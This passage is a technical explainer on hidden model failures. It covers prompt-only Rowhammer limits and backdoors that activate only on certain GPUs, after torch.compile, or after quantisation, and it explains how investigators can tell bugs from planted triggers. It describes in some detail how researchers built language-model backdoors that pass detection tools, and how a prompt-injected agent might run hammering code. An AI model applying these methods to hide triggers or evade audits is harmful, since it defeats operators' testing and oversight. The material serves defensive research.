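In all five GPU attacks, the attacker runs their own program on the GPU. Someone who can only send prompts would have to make the victim's kernels do the hammering. The figures for the A6000 allow a rough estimate of how close a prompt could come if the card runs a language model with 7 billion parameters in fp16, which takes up 14 GB.

The attacker must make the GPU repeatedly read one particular row of memory, plus at least 16 decoy rows in the same bank. A prompt affects which embeddings the GPU reads and which parts of the KV cache it uses, but the serving software decides where these are in memory. The attacker could learn some of this layout on an identical card. Lin and colleagues found that the layout stayed the same across restarts when one program took nearly all the memory, as serving software often does. But the weak cells differ from card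 to card. An attacking program finds them by hammering its own memory and reading it back, which a chatbot user can't do.

The attacker must also activate a row of memory 12,300 times within one 23-millisecond refresh period. To produce one token, the model reads each of its weights about once. The A6000 can read 768 GB per second, so reading 14 GB of weights takes at least 18 milliseconds. A row holds eight separate pieces of data. Even if the GPU fetched each piece separately, it would activate the row only about ten times per refresh period, less than a thousandth of the number needed. The GPU might read parts of the KV cache more often, perhaps a few hundred times per token if a few hundred requests begin with the same text and share its cached results.

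A prompt that repeats one word thousands of times would come closest to hammering, because the GPU looks up the same embedding for each copy within a very short time. But after the first lookup, the embedding is in the GPU's cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, so the later lookups never reach the DRAM. Attacking programs use an instruction to clear data from the cache, but a prompt would have to push the embedding out with other data. The A6000's main cache holds 6 MB and an embedding with 4,096 entries takes up 8 KB, so the prompt would need roughly 770 other embeddings between repeats. Repeating the word 12,300 times this way would require processing over nine million tokens in 23 milliseconds, while serving software typically processes a few thousand tokens at a time.

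**Merging.** Even reads that miss the cache may not each activate the row, because the memory system merges some requests for the same row. Merging is hard to avoid even for people who write their own GPU code. According to the GPUThor paper, it probably cancelled most of the extra activations in GeForge's pattern. Which reads the GPU merges depends on how a kernel divides them among threads, and the wording of a prompt doesn't affect that.

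The attacker's memory-access pattern must stay synchronised with refresh commands that arrive every 1.4 microseconds, or the countermeasure will eventually detect the row being hammered. GPUHammer's program lost synchronisation when it used too many groups of threads, and had to be redesigned. A network request's arrival time can easily vary by a millisecond, or about 700 refresh intervals. Once a kernel has started, the user can't adjust its timing.

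A prompt has some influence over the data values. In the GPUThor tests, the most effective pattern, with all ones in the victim row and all zeros in the rows around it, produced more than half of the flips. A user could perhaps make the KV cache slightly more favourable to an attack, but this would only help if the memory were also being hammered.

The rate and the cache alone seem to rule out a prompt-only attack on this kind of system. Memory is becoming easier to hammer as cells shrink. The number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from about 139,000 in DDR3, an older type of main memory, to 4,800 in LPDDR4, a type used in phones. It would have to fall to about ten before ordinary reads of a large model's weights could flip bits, and memory that fragile would corrupt data in normal use.

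Rowhammer attacks on ordinary computers can be carried out remotely. Researchers have flipped bits with JavaScript on a web page, which runs the attacker's code in the visitor's browser. They have also done it over a network that lets one machine read and write another's memory directly, so the sender chooses the addresses and the rate. A service that accepts only prompts and returns text doesn't let the sender run code or choose which memory addresses are accessed and how fast.

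If an AI agent can run code, a malicious prompt or a web page the agent reads could get it to run a hammering program. The attacker would then not need to control memory through the model's own arithmetic. The Next Web points out that downloaded models, software packages and sandboxed agents may all run code on the GPU.

Operators can reduce this risk by keeping agents' code off the GPUs that run their models, or off GPUs altogether. On some data-centre GPUs, they can also use NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which gives each user separate memory channels. According to GPUHammer, this should block its attack on another user's model, because the two users' data would never share a bank.

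## Can a model be built to misbehave only on certain hardware or after compilation?

Planting a backdoor is much easier for a malicious model supplier, who controls the weights before the victim downloads them, than for a Rowhammer attacker, who has to alter a model that is already running. The supplier can also make the backdoor depend on the machine. In recent experiments, some models gave the right answer on one GPU and a wrong answer on another with the same weights, and others behaved normally until they were compiled to run faster. The GPUs and compilers were standard products that nobody had tampered with.

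Such a backdoor, like an input that exploits rounding differences, is most useful against a victim who tests on one setup and deploys on another. For example, a developer might check a downloaded model on a workstation, then compile it and run it on data-centre GPUs.

### Making two GPUs disagree

A Chimera example is an image that a model labels differently on different backends. To make one, an attacker keeps the model fixed and searches for the image. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller and colleagues instead picked an image at random and altered the model's weights until the model labeled it differently on two GPUs.

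They began by training the model on one GPU to bring the chosen image to a near-tie. The training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

α × (gap between the two highest scores) + β × (amount by which a wrong label beats the correct one) + γ × (squared change in the weights).

The first penalty brings the top two scores closer together. The second keeps the correct label ranked first on that GPU, and the third keeps the weights close to their original values so the model still handles other images normally.

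A near-tie is sometimes enough to make the GPUs disagree, because their rounding differences may change which output scores highest. With a vision transformer (ViT), an image model built mainly from attention layers, this training alone produced a disagreement in 56% of attempts.

To do better, Möller and colleagues made 256 slightly different copies of the model and ran the image through each on both GPUs. They had to search by trial and error because the difference between two GPUs has no useful gradient. In half the copies, they renumbered the neurons and rearranged the weights to match. This leaves the exact result unchanged, but the GPU adds the same terms in a different order and so rounds differently. In the other half, they flipped five bits in the weights, which changes the exact result slightly.

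They repeated the whole process up to six times and discarded any copy that lost more than 5% of the original model's performance. Renumbering raised the success rate on the ViT from 56% to 90%, bit flips raised it to 94%, and using both raised it to 96%.

### Results on five GPU configurations

Möller and colleagues ran experiments on an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000 and a second A100 configuration with only part of the card available through NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature. They made 100 attempts for each pair of configurations, each with a fresh copy of the model and a new photograph from ImageNet. They also tried to make a model fail on one chosen configuration but stay correct on all the others. The table gives the range of average success rates across the GPUs, excluding one pair that gave identical results.

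| Goal | ViT | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs disagree (fp32) | 94–98% | 100% | 100% |
| Only one chosen GPU is wrong | 64–93% | 90–99% | 94–99% |

A whole A100 and a partition of one use the same chip, and they produced exactly the same bits when running ResNet-18. The attacker had no difference to exploit, so every attempt failed. With the other two models, partitioning the card changed the arithmetic enough for the attack to work. A customer who moved from a whole A100 to part of one could therefore, in principle, activate a backdoor.

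The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the change. Running them in fp32 offered little protection. Higher precision makes accidental near-ties rarer, but a model supplier can make the margin as small as the format allows.

This backdoor's main weakness is that it works only for images the attacker chose in advance. Möller and colleagues could prepare up to four images in one model with a success rate above 50%, but the attack became ineffective with more than four. Each image needs its own near-tie, and adjusting the weights for one disturbs the others. The attacker must later get one of those exact images to the victim's model, because putting a sticker on a different image would not trigger the backdoor.

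### Defences against hardware triggers

Möller and colleagues took the backdoors they had made and changed the conditions in which the models ran.

The backdoors kept working when random noise of up to about 1,000 ULPs was added to the image, but quickly stopped working as the noise grew beyond that. For a bright pixel, 1,000 ULPs is less than a sixtieth of one brightness level, so a defender could probably add enough noise to disable the backdoors without affecting the model's accuracy.

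Changing the batch size did not reliably disable the backdoors. Depending on the model and the GPUs, their success rate stayed near 100%, fell to about 50% or 20%, or dropped to almost zero. Mixed precision, which runs some operations in 16 bits instead of 32, left about 25% of the backdoors working in the ViT, 20% in EfficientNet and 10% in ResNet.

Fine-tuning was the most effective defence. After a single training step on 256 ordinary images, 6% of the backdoors still worked in the ViT, 0.3% in ResNet and none in EfficientNet. After three steps, fewer than 1% worked in any model. Fine-tuning works because almost any change to the weights breaks the near-tie that the backdoors depend on.

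In these tests, the attacker prepared the backdoors without expecting a defence. An attacker who knew that the victim would fine-tune the model might be able to make a more robust backdoor, but its margin would probably be too wide for rounding differences to cross.

### Backdoors that appear after compilation

A compiler makes a model faster partly by combining operations. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example in which a model computes

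((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0.

The compiler precomputes the constants and replaces this with 0.1 × x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding happens at different points. On 100 random images for each of three models, compilation changed the outputs by about a millionth or less and never changed a label.

Chen and colleagues used these tiny changes to build a backdoor triggered by a small patch of pixels that works on almost any image. They split the model at its first activation function, a step that typically keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. They designed the patch to produce larger values at that point than any ordinary image does.

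Chen and colleagues then subtracted a threshold that falls between the compiled and uncompiled values. Suppose the patch produces 5.000001 in the compiled model and 5.000000 in the original. Subtracting 5.000000 leaves a tiny positive number in the compiled model and zero in the original. Ordinary images produce smaller values, so they end up at zero in both. The researchers trained the later layers to output the attacker's chosen label for the tiny positive number and the correct label in every other case.

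The patch probably works on so many images because the first layer of these models processes only a few pixels at a time. In the middle of the patch, all of those pixels belong to the patch, so each version of the model rounds in the same way there whatever the rest of the image contains.

The experiments covered six image classifiers, three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the patch produced the attacker's label about as often as random guessing would. After compilation, it did so at least 96.6% of the time, and usually more than 99.8%. On ordinary images, the compiled and uncompiled models agreed on at least 99.9% of labels. The method also succeeded 100% of the time on one image model with NVIDIA's TensorRT compiler, and 99% of the time on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa.

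An attacker can also target a single setup. Chen and colleagues built a model in which the patch worked 99.8% of the time when PyTorch's compiler compiled the model for a GPU. With the same compiler on a CPU, or with either of the other compilers, the patch did no better than chance.

Fine-tuning helped less than it did against hardware triggers. It cut the success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5% on three models, where random guessing would give about 10%, 10% and 1%. The difference is plausible because the later layers have learned a strong response to the patch, while a hardware trigger depends on one image staying exactly at a boundary. The comparison is rough because the two studies fine-tuned different models in different ways.

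### Language models and torch.compile

PyTorch normally runs a model one operation at a time, which is called eager mode. Its torch.compile function combines operations and generates faster kernels for them. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built language models that behave well in eager mode but misbehave once compiled.

The simpler method resembles the hardware attack. It fine-tunes the model until the right answer and the attacker's answer score almost equally on one chosen prompt, so that compilation changes which one the model gives. Across four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and four tasks, it succeeded 80–100% of the time. But it works only for the chosen prompt and can make the model less accurate on other prompts. One model's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 100% to about 79%.

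Their second method uses a trigger word that works in many prompts. It relies on gates, parts of each layer that let a signal through when their input is positive and mostly block it when the input is negative. Wang and colleagues ran prompts containing the trigger word in both modes and recorded the lists of numbers that reached the gates. They then calculated the direction that best separates the two modes:

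direction = S⁻¹ × (average when compiled − average in eager mode),

where S measures how much the numbers vary between prompts within one mode. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to differences that are small but consistent.

They changed some of the gates' weights so that the gates respond to that direction, and tend to open in the compiled model and stay shut in eager mode. In the smallest Llama model tested, this changed only 2.44% of the gate weights in one layer. They then trained the later layers to give the attacker's answer when those gates open.

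The tests used seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions with two possible answers. In one task, the model had to judge whether a proposed medical treatment was safe. A successful attack would make it approve 30,000 mg of aspirin for a mild fever. Wang and colleagues tested the same approach with CUDA Graphs, which records and replays a series of GPU operations, and with INT8 quantisation, which stores the weights as 8-bit integers.

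| Optimisation | Attacker's answer with it off | Attacker's answer with it on |
|---|---|---|
| torch.compile | 11% | 85% |
| CUDA Graphs | 41% | about 60% |
| INT8 quantisation | 4% | 95% |

The percentages are averages for prompts that contain the trigger word. The attack distinguishes poorly between CUDA Graphs and eager mode, probably because replaying operations changes their timing more than their arithmetic. Quantisation changes the computed values much more and gives the clearest separation.

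Wang and colleagues also loaded the models made for torch.compile into vLLM without adapting them. The average success rate fell to 55%, with large differences between models. When a question has only two answers, an average near 50% might partly result from the trigger making the model's answers erratic, so this is weaker evidence that the backdoor carries over to vLLM.

An earlier version of the attack used optimised embedding values as its trigger rather than a word that someone could type, and it added an extra bias term to the network, which careful inspection might reveal. The new version removes both limits. The first may never have been a serious obstacle for a model supplier, who also controls the embedding table and could assign the optimised values to a rare token. Chen and colleagues optimised the embeddings of their trigger tokens in a similar way.

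There is still little evidence for longer answers. The main tests compared only the scores of the two permitted answers, and each experiment ran once. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model accepts a harmful request after compilation, but its refusal in eager mode is only partial, because it apologises and then begins to offer the requested strategy.

The defences gave mixed results. Adding noise to the embeddings cut the average success rate from 85% to 47%, but barely affected one of the models. With higher precision, the models gave the attacker's answer 77% of the time both when compiled and in eager mode. The backdoor therefore no longer depended on compilation, which made it easier to find in testing but just as harmful. Fine-tuning the later layers on clean examples worked best, reducing the average success rate to 0.6% and the highest for any model to 2%.

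### Quantisation as an older trigger

Researchers had used quantisation to activate backdoors several years earlier. Quantisation is an easier trigger because the attacker can predict exactly how each weight will change. If the smaller format has steps of 0.1, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can train a model that misbehaves after rounding, then adjust the original weights until the unrounded model behaves well, while keeping every rounded value the same. Wang and colleagues cite a demonstration on conventional neural networks by Ma and colleagues (2023), and one on language models by Egashira and colleagues in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). Egashira and colleagues extended the attack in 2025 to GGUF, a common file format for running language models on personal computers. The 95% success rate with INT8 shows that the problem remained in 2026. The quantisation attack is probably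 the most practical of this type, since many users download a full-precision model and quantise it themselves.

### Networks that detect their environment

A model can also contain neurons that test how the machine does arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built several of these into a network that recognises handwritten digits. The simplest one calculates

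16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

In fp32, the gap between neighbouring numbers at that size is 2, so the 1 disappears and the result is 0. In fp64, the result is 1. The rest of the network can use this value as a switch. One version of the network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in fp64 and 0.11% in fp32, while another was accurate in fp32 but not in fp64.

Other neurons detect the order of addition. One such neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 16,777,216 and subtracts it. Working from left to right gives 512. If the machine starts with the large number, rounding removes each 1 it adds, and the result is 0.

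Szász and colleagues tried three such detectors in eight environments, each combining one of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and one of two batch sizes. One detector triggered the bad behaviour in five of the environments and another in one. The third, which was the hardest for verifiers, never did. With the first detector, changing only the batch size could trigger the bad behaviour. PyTorch on a GPU classified 0.11% of the images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

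Szász and colleagues built these networks mainly to mislead robustness verifiers. Jia and Rinard had done this by searching for unusual images, whereas Szász and colleagues put the problem in the network. All eight verifiers they tested missed both the precision detector and the hardest order detector. Szász and colleagues suggest that a useful proof would have to follow the same number format, rounding rules and order of addition as the deployed system, which is feasible only if the system always adds in the same order.

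This design is rather crude as a practical attack. A weight of nearly 17 million would stand out among ordinary weights. The network also fails on almost every image once the switch is on, so a normal accuracy test in the affected environment would expose the problem. An attacker could avoid detection by that test by also requiring a trigger in the image.

### Testing on one setup and deploying on another

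A test result applies to the weights together with the software and hardware that ran them. Operators who want to rely on a safety test should therefore run it on the version that will serve users, after compilation and quantisation, with realistic batches and on every type of chip the service uses. Updating the compiler or driver can also change the rounding, so a backdoor that was dormant during testing might become active months later.

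Matching the setups would catch a network that fails on everything in production, but it would not reveal a hidden trigger that the test data doesn't contain. Comparing the two setups on ordinary inputs doesn't help much either. In the compiler experiments, a developer who compared labels before and after compilation would have seen almost perfect agreement. (Chen and colleagues also found inputs that change label after compilation in popular models that nobody had altered.)

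When the setups match, tools for finding backdoors can examine the version that contains one. Chen and colleagues ran four such tools on their models before compilation, and the models looked about as normal as clean ones. Running the tools after compilation can be difficult, because many compilers produce a program that no longer supports the gradient calculations some of the tools need. But Wang and colleagues point out that torch.compile, the most convenient compiler for PyTorch users, preserves gradients.

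Operators can also fine-tune every downloaded model on data they trust before testing it. This was the most effective defence tested against hardware triggers and against the language-model backdoors, but it only weakened the compiler-triggered backdoors in image classifiers. Fine-tuning takes some computing time, and operators have to make sure it doesn't weaken the model's safety training.

When a deployed model gives a suspicious answer, an engineer should repeat the input on the same type of GPU with the same software, number format and batch size, because a correct answer on a development machine doesn't rule out a backdoor. An engineer can only do this if the operator records those details with each request.

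### Does a model supplier need such a complicated backdoor?

Someone who can alter a model's weights can plant an ordinary backdoor that works on every machine. Chen and colleagues compared their method with BELT, which also had a success rate close to 100% after compilation. BELT doesn't require the attacker to know the victim's compiler, and a software update is unlikely to disable it. On two tasks, ordinary fine-tuning gave one version of the language model Mistral-7B a trigger that worked every time, with or without compilation, while their more complicated method worked 96–100% of the time.

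Most attackers probably don't need a backdoor that depends on hardware or compilation. An ordinary backdoor can also pass a normal test, because a victim who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance.

The extra work makes sense mainly when the victim will scan the model for backdoors before deploying it on a different setup. BELT's models scored clearly more suspicious than clean ones on the four detection tools, while the compiler-triggered models passed. A machine-dependent trigger could also help an attacker who wants to harm one customer with unusual hardware, or who expects investigators to rerun a suspicious input on another machine.

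These benefits depend on the victim leaving the weights almost unchanged. Many people download open models to fine-tune them, which would probably remove or weaken the backdoor even if they didn't know it was there.

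## How can a bug be told from a deliberate trigger?

A defective chip, a bug in a GPU kernel and a backdoor that works only on certain GPUs can all make a model fail on one machine and answer correctly on another. An engineer investigating such a failure usually can't tell at first whether anyone intended it.

There are three main explanations: a random hardware fault, an innocent software bug, or a trigger that someone planted in the weights or software. (Ordinary rounding that tips a near-tie counts as a bug here, although strictly nothing is wrong.)

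| | Random hardware fault | Innocent software bug | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it repeat? | Sometimes, often irregularly | Yes, if all the conditions recur, including batch and timing | Yes, under the attacker's conditions |
| Where does it appear? | On one particular chip | Wherever the same software runs, or on one GPU model | Everywhere, or only on the setup the attacker chose |
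| Does content matter? | Sometimes, through values that mean nothing to a person | Often, through length, shape or special values | Yes, through a particular input or pattern |
| Does anyone benefit? | Only by luck | Only by luck | Usually |

The last two columns differ clearly only in the bottom row, so technical tests are good at identifying faulty chips but much worse at showing intent. Benefiting from a bug doesn't prove that someone planted it either, because an attacker can find and exploit an accidental one.

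### Repeat the request and rebuild the batch

The easiest test is to send the same request again, with the same settings and random seed, to the same machine. If the odd answer returns every time, it wasn't caused by a one-off event such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. If it doesn't return, the test rules out very little, since a defective chip may fail only occasionally and a software bug may depend on timing.

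Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a rare measurement of how often such a test finds hardware corruption. During training on TPUs, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums of each chip's intermediate results. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed genuine hardware corruption, so most of the suspicious steps had another explanation.

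For a deployed model, the engineer also has to recreate the other requests in the batch. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates sequences of overlapping and cancelled requests, then replays the ones that cause problems. The tool found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, and developers confirmed 10.

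In one case, a request picked up stale KV cache entries from another request, and the model confidently gave a wrong value copied from the other prompt. The cause was a bug, though the affected user might well suspect sabotage. Repeating that user's prompt alone would not have reproduced the error. In another case, SGLang crashed only after it had processed further, unrelated requests, so the last request before the crash did not cause it.

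Batch-invariant kernels help separate the causes. If the answer still changes with the neighbouring requests when these kernels are on, rounding is not the reason, and the requests are probably sharing data they shouldn't. If the answer stops changing, a near-tie is the likely cause. A deliberate trigger is still possible, because changing the batch size also disabled some of the hardware-triggered backdoors that Möller and colleagues built.

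### Change the device

The engineer should first rerun the input on another GPU of the same model, with the same software. Ma and colleagues confirmed that all 15 of their healthy machines gave exactly the same results when the compiler fixed the order of operations, so any difference under those conditions points to a fault in one machine. A single matching run doesn't rule out a fault, because errors on some of the faulty machines came in bursts, with none most of the time.

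If every GPU of that model gives the odd answer, the cause isn't a random fault. If only one machine does, the engineer should reinstall its software before blaming the chip, since an intruder could have altered the driver on that machine alone.

The next step is to try a different GPU model. If the answer is correct there, the failure depends on the type of GPU or the kernels that the software selects for it. The cause could still be a kernel bug, an unlucky near-tie, or a hardware-triggered backdoor designed to give the right answer on the engineer's development machine.

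### Why correct runs may not match

A bit-by-bit mismatch between two runs does not prove a fault, because valid runs often differ. Using another GPU or batch size, for example, can change the order of the additions. These differences can also change the generated text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers.

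Bitwise comparison works if the operator prepares for it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes how to record an outsourced fine-tuning job so that an auditor can replay parts of it. With deterministic arithmetic, all 2,100 training steps tested on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters matched exactly. On the two models tested most fully, accuracy stayed within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary bf16 training.

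An auditor who knows which GPU did the original work can also simulate that GPU with the software model from Badash and colleagues, which reproduced even 4,096 × 4,096 matrix multiplications exactly.

Otherwise, the engineer has to decide how large a difference is too large. Karvonen and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. Many serving programs choose a token by calculating

score + temperature × random noise

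for each candidate and taking the highest total. With the same seed, a trusted copy of the model adds the same noise, so only differences in the scores can change the choice. Over 98% of tokens matched in their experiments. For the rest, they measured how far the service's token fell below the trusted copy's choice, and compared the average with results from honest machines.

This method detected a model with 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It was less sensitive when the honest machines included both A100s and H200s, because the mix widened the normal range. Averaging over many tokens is also a poor way to find a trigger that changes one answer in a million.

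### Run a high-precision reference

A reference run uses the same weights and input in fp32 or fp64, preferably with simple, trusted code. Its most useful result is the margin between the two highest-scoring answers. If "no" wins by a wide margin in the reference run but the service returned "yes", ordinary rounding is ruled out, though a software bug, a hardware fault or a backdoor that amplifies tiny differences could still be responsible. If the two answers nearly tie, rounding is enough to explain the changed answer.

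Zhao and colleagues use a similar rule to filter their results. Their tool finds the first token that differs between the original answer and a clean replay. If the original token is still among the top candidates in the replay and almost as likely as the new one, the tool treats the difference as harmless. It treats a large gap in likelihood as evidence of a real fault.

The right threshold varies between models and between layers, because rounding errors accumulate. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, estimate it by running a trusted version of the model twice, the second time with inputs changed by about one rounding step. They record how much this tiny change affects each layer, using

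relative error = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖,

where A and B are the two outputs and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. If the system under test differs from the trusted version by much more than this, it probably has a bug. TTrace then gives every part of the model the same inputs in both versions, so that an error in one part can't spread and the faulty part stands out.

Jiang and colleagues used TTrace to detect 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a framework for training large models on many GPUs. One of the known bugs took 4,000 training steps, or more than six hours, to throw the loss off by 3%, but TTrace needs only one step to detect it.

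These tools dismiss small differences because they are built to find accidental bugs. The same rule could help an attacker hide a backdoor in a near-tie, so security investigators should also check how the near-tie arose.

In an fp32 image classifier, a very close tie between the top two scores is suspicious in itself. If the gap between them were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, only one photograph in 10 million would have a gap of less than a millionth, which is about the size of the differences that compilers introduce. When such a tie appears, someone has probably adjusted either the photograph or the weights. If the tie disappears when the photograph is run through the publisher's original weights, that suggests the weights were altered. In bf16 language models, near-ties are so common that finding one is weak evidence of tampering.

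If the reference gives the same wrong answer by a wide margin, the arithmetic didn't cause the error. The model may have learned something false, or it may contain an ordinary backdoor that works on every machine.

### Switch off compilation

If the odd answer remains when the engineer runs the model without compiling it, the compiler isn't needed to produce it. If the answer becomes correct, the cause could still be a compiler bug, an innocent near-tie in the scores or a backdoor that depends on compilation. A small difference in scores between the compiled and uncompiled runs is normal and isn't evidence for any of these causes.

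Comparing the two versions layer by layer can help identify the cause. A compiler bug would often produce a large error at the faulty operation, while an accidental near-tie would show small differences throughout. The backdoors that Chen and colleagues built would show a tiny difference at first, which later layers turn into a confident wrong answer. That pattern would be fairly strong evidence of a deliberate trigger, since ordinary models are not trained to react so strongly to a difference of a millionth.

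Switching to another compiler is a weaker test than turning compilation off, because a deliberate trigger can work across compilers. One of their models, prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU, misbehaved in every combination of compiler and processor they tried. But turning compilation off can hide an accidental bug by changing the surrounding code, much as debugging tools changed the behaviour of Claude's token-selection bug.

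### Check where everything came from

Provenance is the history of who made the weights and software, who changed them and when. An engineer can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file with the one the publisher lists. A match rules out tampering with the file after publication, but the publisher could still have planted a backdoor. The engineer also needs to check the copy in GPU memory, since a Rowhammer attack changes only that copy.

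Software is harder to check because a compromised compiler can insert malicious code that isn't in the source. One way to detect this is to build the compiler from its source with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to build the same source again. If the builds are reproducible, this should give an exact copy of the official compiler. Users can't do this with NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

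Customers who only have access to a service can check very little. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews several ways to verify that a provider runs the right model, and finds only one that needs no help from the provider. That method compares the service's answers with those from a reference copy of the weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it detected a range of changes with a median probability of 77.4%. For a closed model, customers can only compare the service's answers with its past ones. Neither comparison is likely to reveal a rare trigger that the test prompts don't contain.

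### Finding the layer where the answer changes

Möller and colleagues developed a more detailed test, called cross-hardware activation patching, for models that give different answers on two GPUs. One GPU runs the model up to a given layer, and the other finishes the calculation from that intermediate result. The researchers repeat this for each layer.

Suppose the A100 says "cat" and the H100 says "dog". For each switching point, they calculate

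gap = score for "cat" − score for "dog".

The gap is negative when the H100 runs every layer and positive when the A100 does. If moving just the first layer to the A100 makes the gap positive, the difference between the two GPUs in that layer is enough to change the answer.

They applied this to their own backdoored models. In the example traces for the vision transformer, most of the change came from the first layer, which cuts the image into patches and is the model's only convolution. In ResNet and EfficientNet, the two convolutional networks, small differences accumulated across the layers, with no single layer responsible. The gap moved up and down like a random walk until it crossed zero.

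The result for the vision transformer may depend on which GPUs are compared. Möller and colleagues' example compares an A100 with an H100, but they also write that the first layer shows no measurable difference between an H100 and an A100 or A40. They don't explain the discrepancy, though they report that the attack worked just as often when only the small differences in later layers remained.

Patching shows where the arithmetic differs, but not whether someone created the near-tie on purpose. The experiment didn't include accidental near-ties, which would probably produce similar traces. An engineer could use the test to find a problematic kernel, but would need other evidence to accuse anyone.

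### How OpenAI separated two causes

*Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes an OpenAI investigation into failures in Rockset, a database system that ChatGPT uses to search conversations and connected documents. The investigation separated a hardware defect from a software bug. The failures occurred on ordinary processors, not in GPU arithmetic, but the method would work for GPU failures too.

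Rockset was crashing because functions finished and then tried to continue at an invalid address. Sometimes the stored return address was zero. In other crashes, the processor's record of its position in the stack (the memory that tracks unfinished functions) was off by 8 bytes. Hardware and the code that handles exceptions (C++'s mechanism for reporting errors) were both causing crashes, but engineers had studied a few crashes in great detail and assumed they had one cause. They ruled out hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine, and they ruled out the exception code because some of the crashes didn't involve it.

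The investigators' breakthrough came when they stopped studying crashes one at a time and looked at them all together. ChatGPT wrote a script that examined the saved memory from every production crash over the previous year and sorted the crashes by symptom, which revealed two separate groups.

The crashes with the 8-byte error all came from one region and had a clear start date. Engineers traced them to a single physical machine whose processor sometimes miscalculated. Several weeks of stress tests failed to reproduce the error, but the crashes stopped once OpenAI took the machine out of service.

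The crashes with a zero address occurred in many places but always during exception handling. They came from an 18-year-old bug in GNU libunwind, an open-source library. While restoring the program's state after an exception, the library briefly read from memory it had already released. If the operating system interrupted the program at that moment, it could overwrite the address.

The dangerous moment lasted only about a ten-billionth of a second, but it could still explain more than a dozen crashes a day. Rockset interrupted itself about every hundredth of a second of processor time, so each exception had roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of failing. An overloaded machine could produce 10,000 exceptions a second, enough for a crash every three hours or so. The crashes had started only recently because a change earlier in the year made the interruptions use more memory, which let them reach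 the vulnerable address.

The calculation shows that these crashes needed no attacker, although their exact timing might look deliberate. Both groups of crashes occurred mostly in the same function, but for separate reasons. That function was always active when Rockset threw exceptions to slow down incoming data, and the faulty machine was of a type that spent most of its processor time in it.

Operators could sort strange model answers in the same way, by chip, software version, start date, input length and customer. A faulty chip should produce a cluster on one machine, and a software bug should often produce one that starts with an update. A planted trigger might produce a cluster around one phrase, one account or one beneficiary. Operators would need more than one strange answer to see any of these patterns.

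### Triggers that nobody planted

Chen and colleagues found reliable triggers in models they had not altered, so a reliable trigger does not prove that a model has a backdoor. They used PyTorch's compiler on a GPU to compile the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2025, including one with more than 220 million downloads.

For each model, they started with 100 photographs and adjusted the pixels to minimise

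(highest score − second-highest score)².

They kept an image if the compiled and uncompiled models then gave it different labels. Next, they replaced the least important pixels with random values, a few at a time, as long as the labels still differed in more than 80% of trials. The remaining pixels were the trigger. They found triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

Someone is very unlikely to have planted backdoors in nearly a third of these models, which came from many different organisations. The triggers are better explained by the label boundaries in every classifier, combined with the small changes that compilation makes. The search needed access to the weights, so an attacker could run it on any model whose weights are public.

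Natural triggers differ from the planted ones in the same paper. In one example, Chen and colleagues could replace 25,373 pixels, about half of a typical 224 × 224 image, without disabling the trigger, so the trigger took up the other half. Their planted trigger was a small patch that worked on almost any image and produced a label chosen in advance. A compact trigger with a useful result is therefore better evidence of intent than the existence of a trigger alone.

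A trigger's survival after fine-tuning is poor evidence that someone planted it. After fine-tuning three smaller models, Chen and colleagues still found 88, 98 and 126 natural triggers in tests with 1,000 inputs.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some planted triggers cannot be found by inspection, however careful, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any rejected application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

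The first construction works for any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. An inspector who can only send inputs has practically no chance of finding one that triggers the change. Even after seeing some triggered inputs, the inspector can't make a new one.

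Someone who can read the model might notice the signature check in this first backdoor. The second construction is hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and training data. The attacker runs the normal training method on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof that this backdoor stays hidden applies to a method called random Fourier features, and it assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. A similar proof for a network with a single hidden layer makes the same assumption about sparse principal component analysis.

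These proofs show that a clean result from a detection tool can't, in general, prove that a model is safe, although they don't show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model trained in the usual way.

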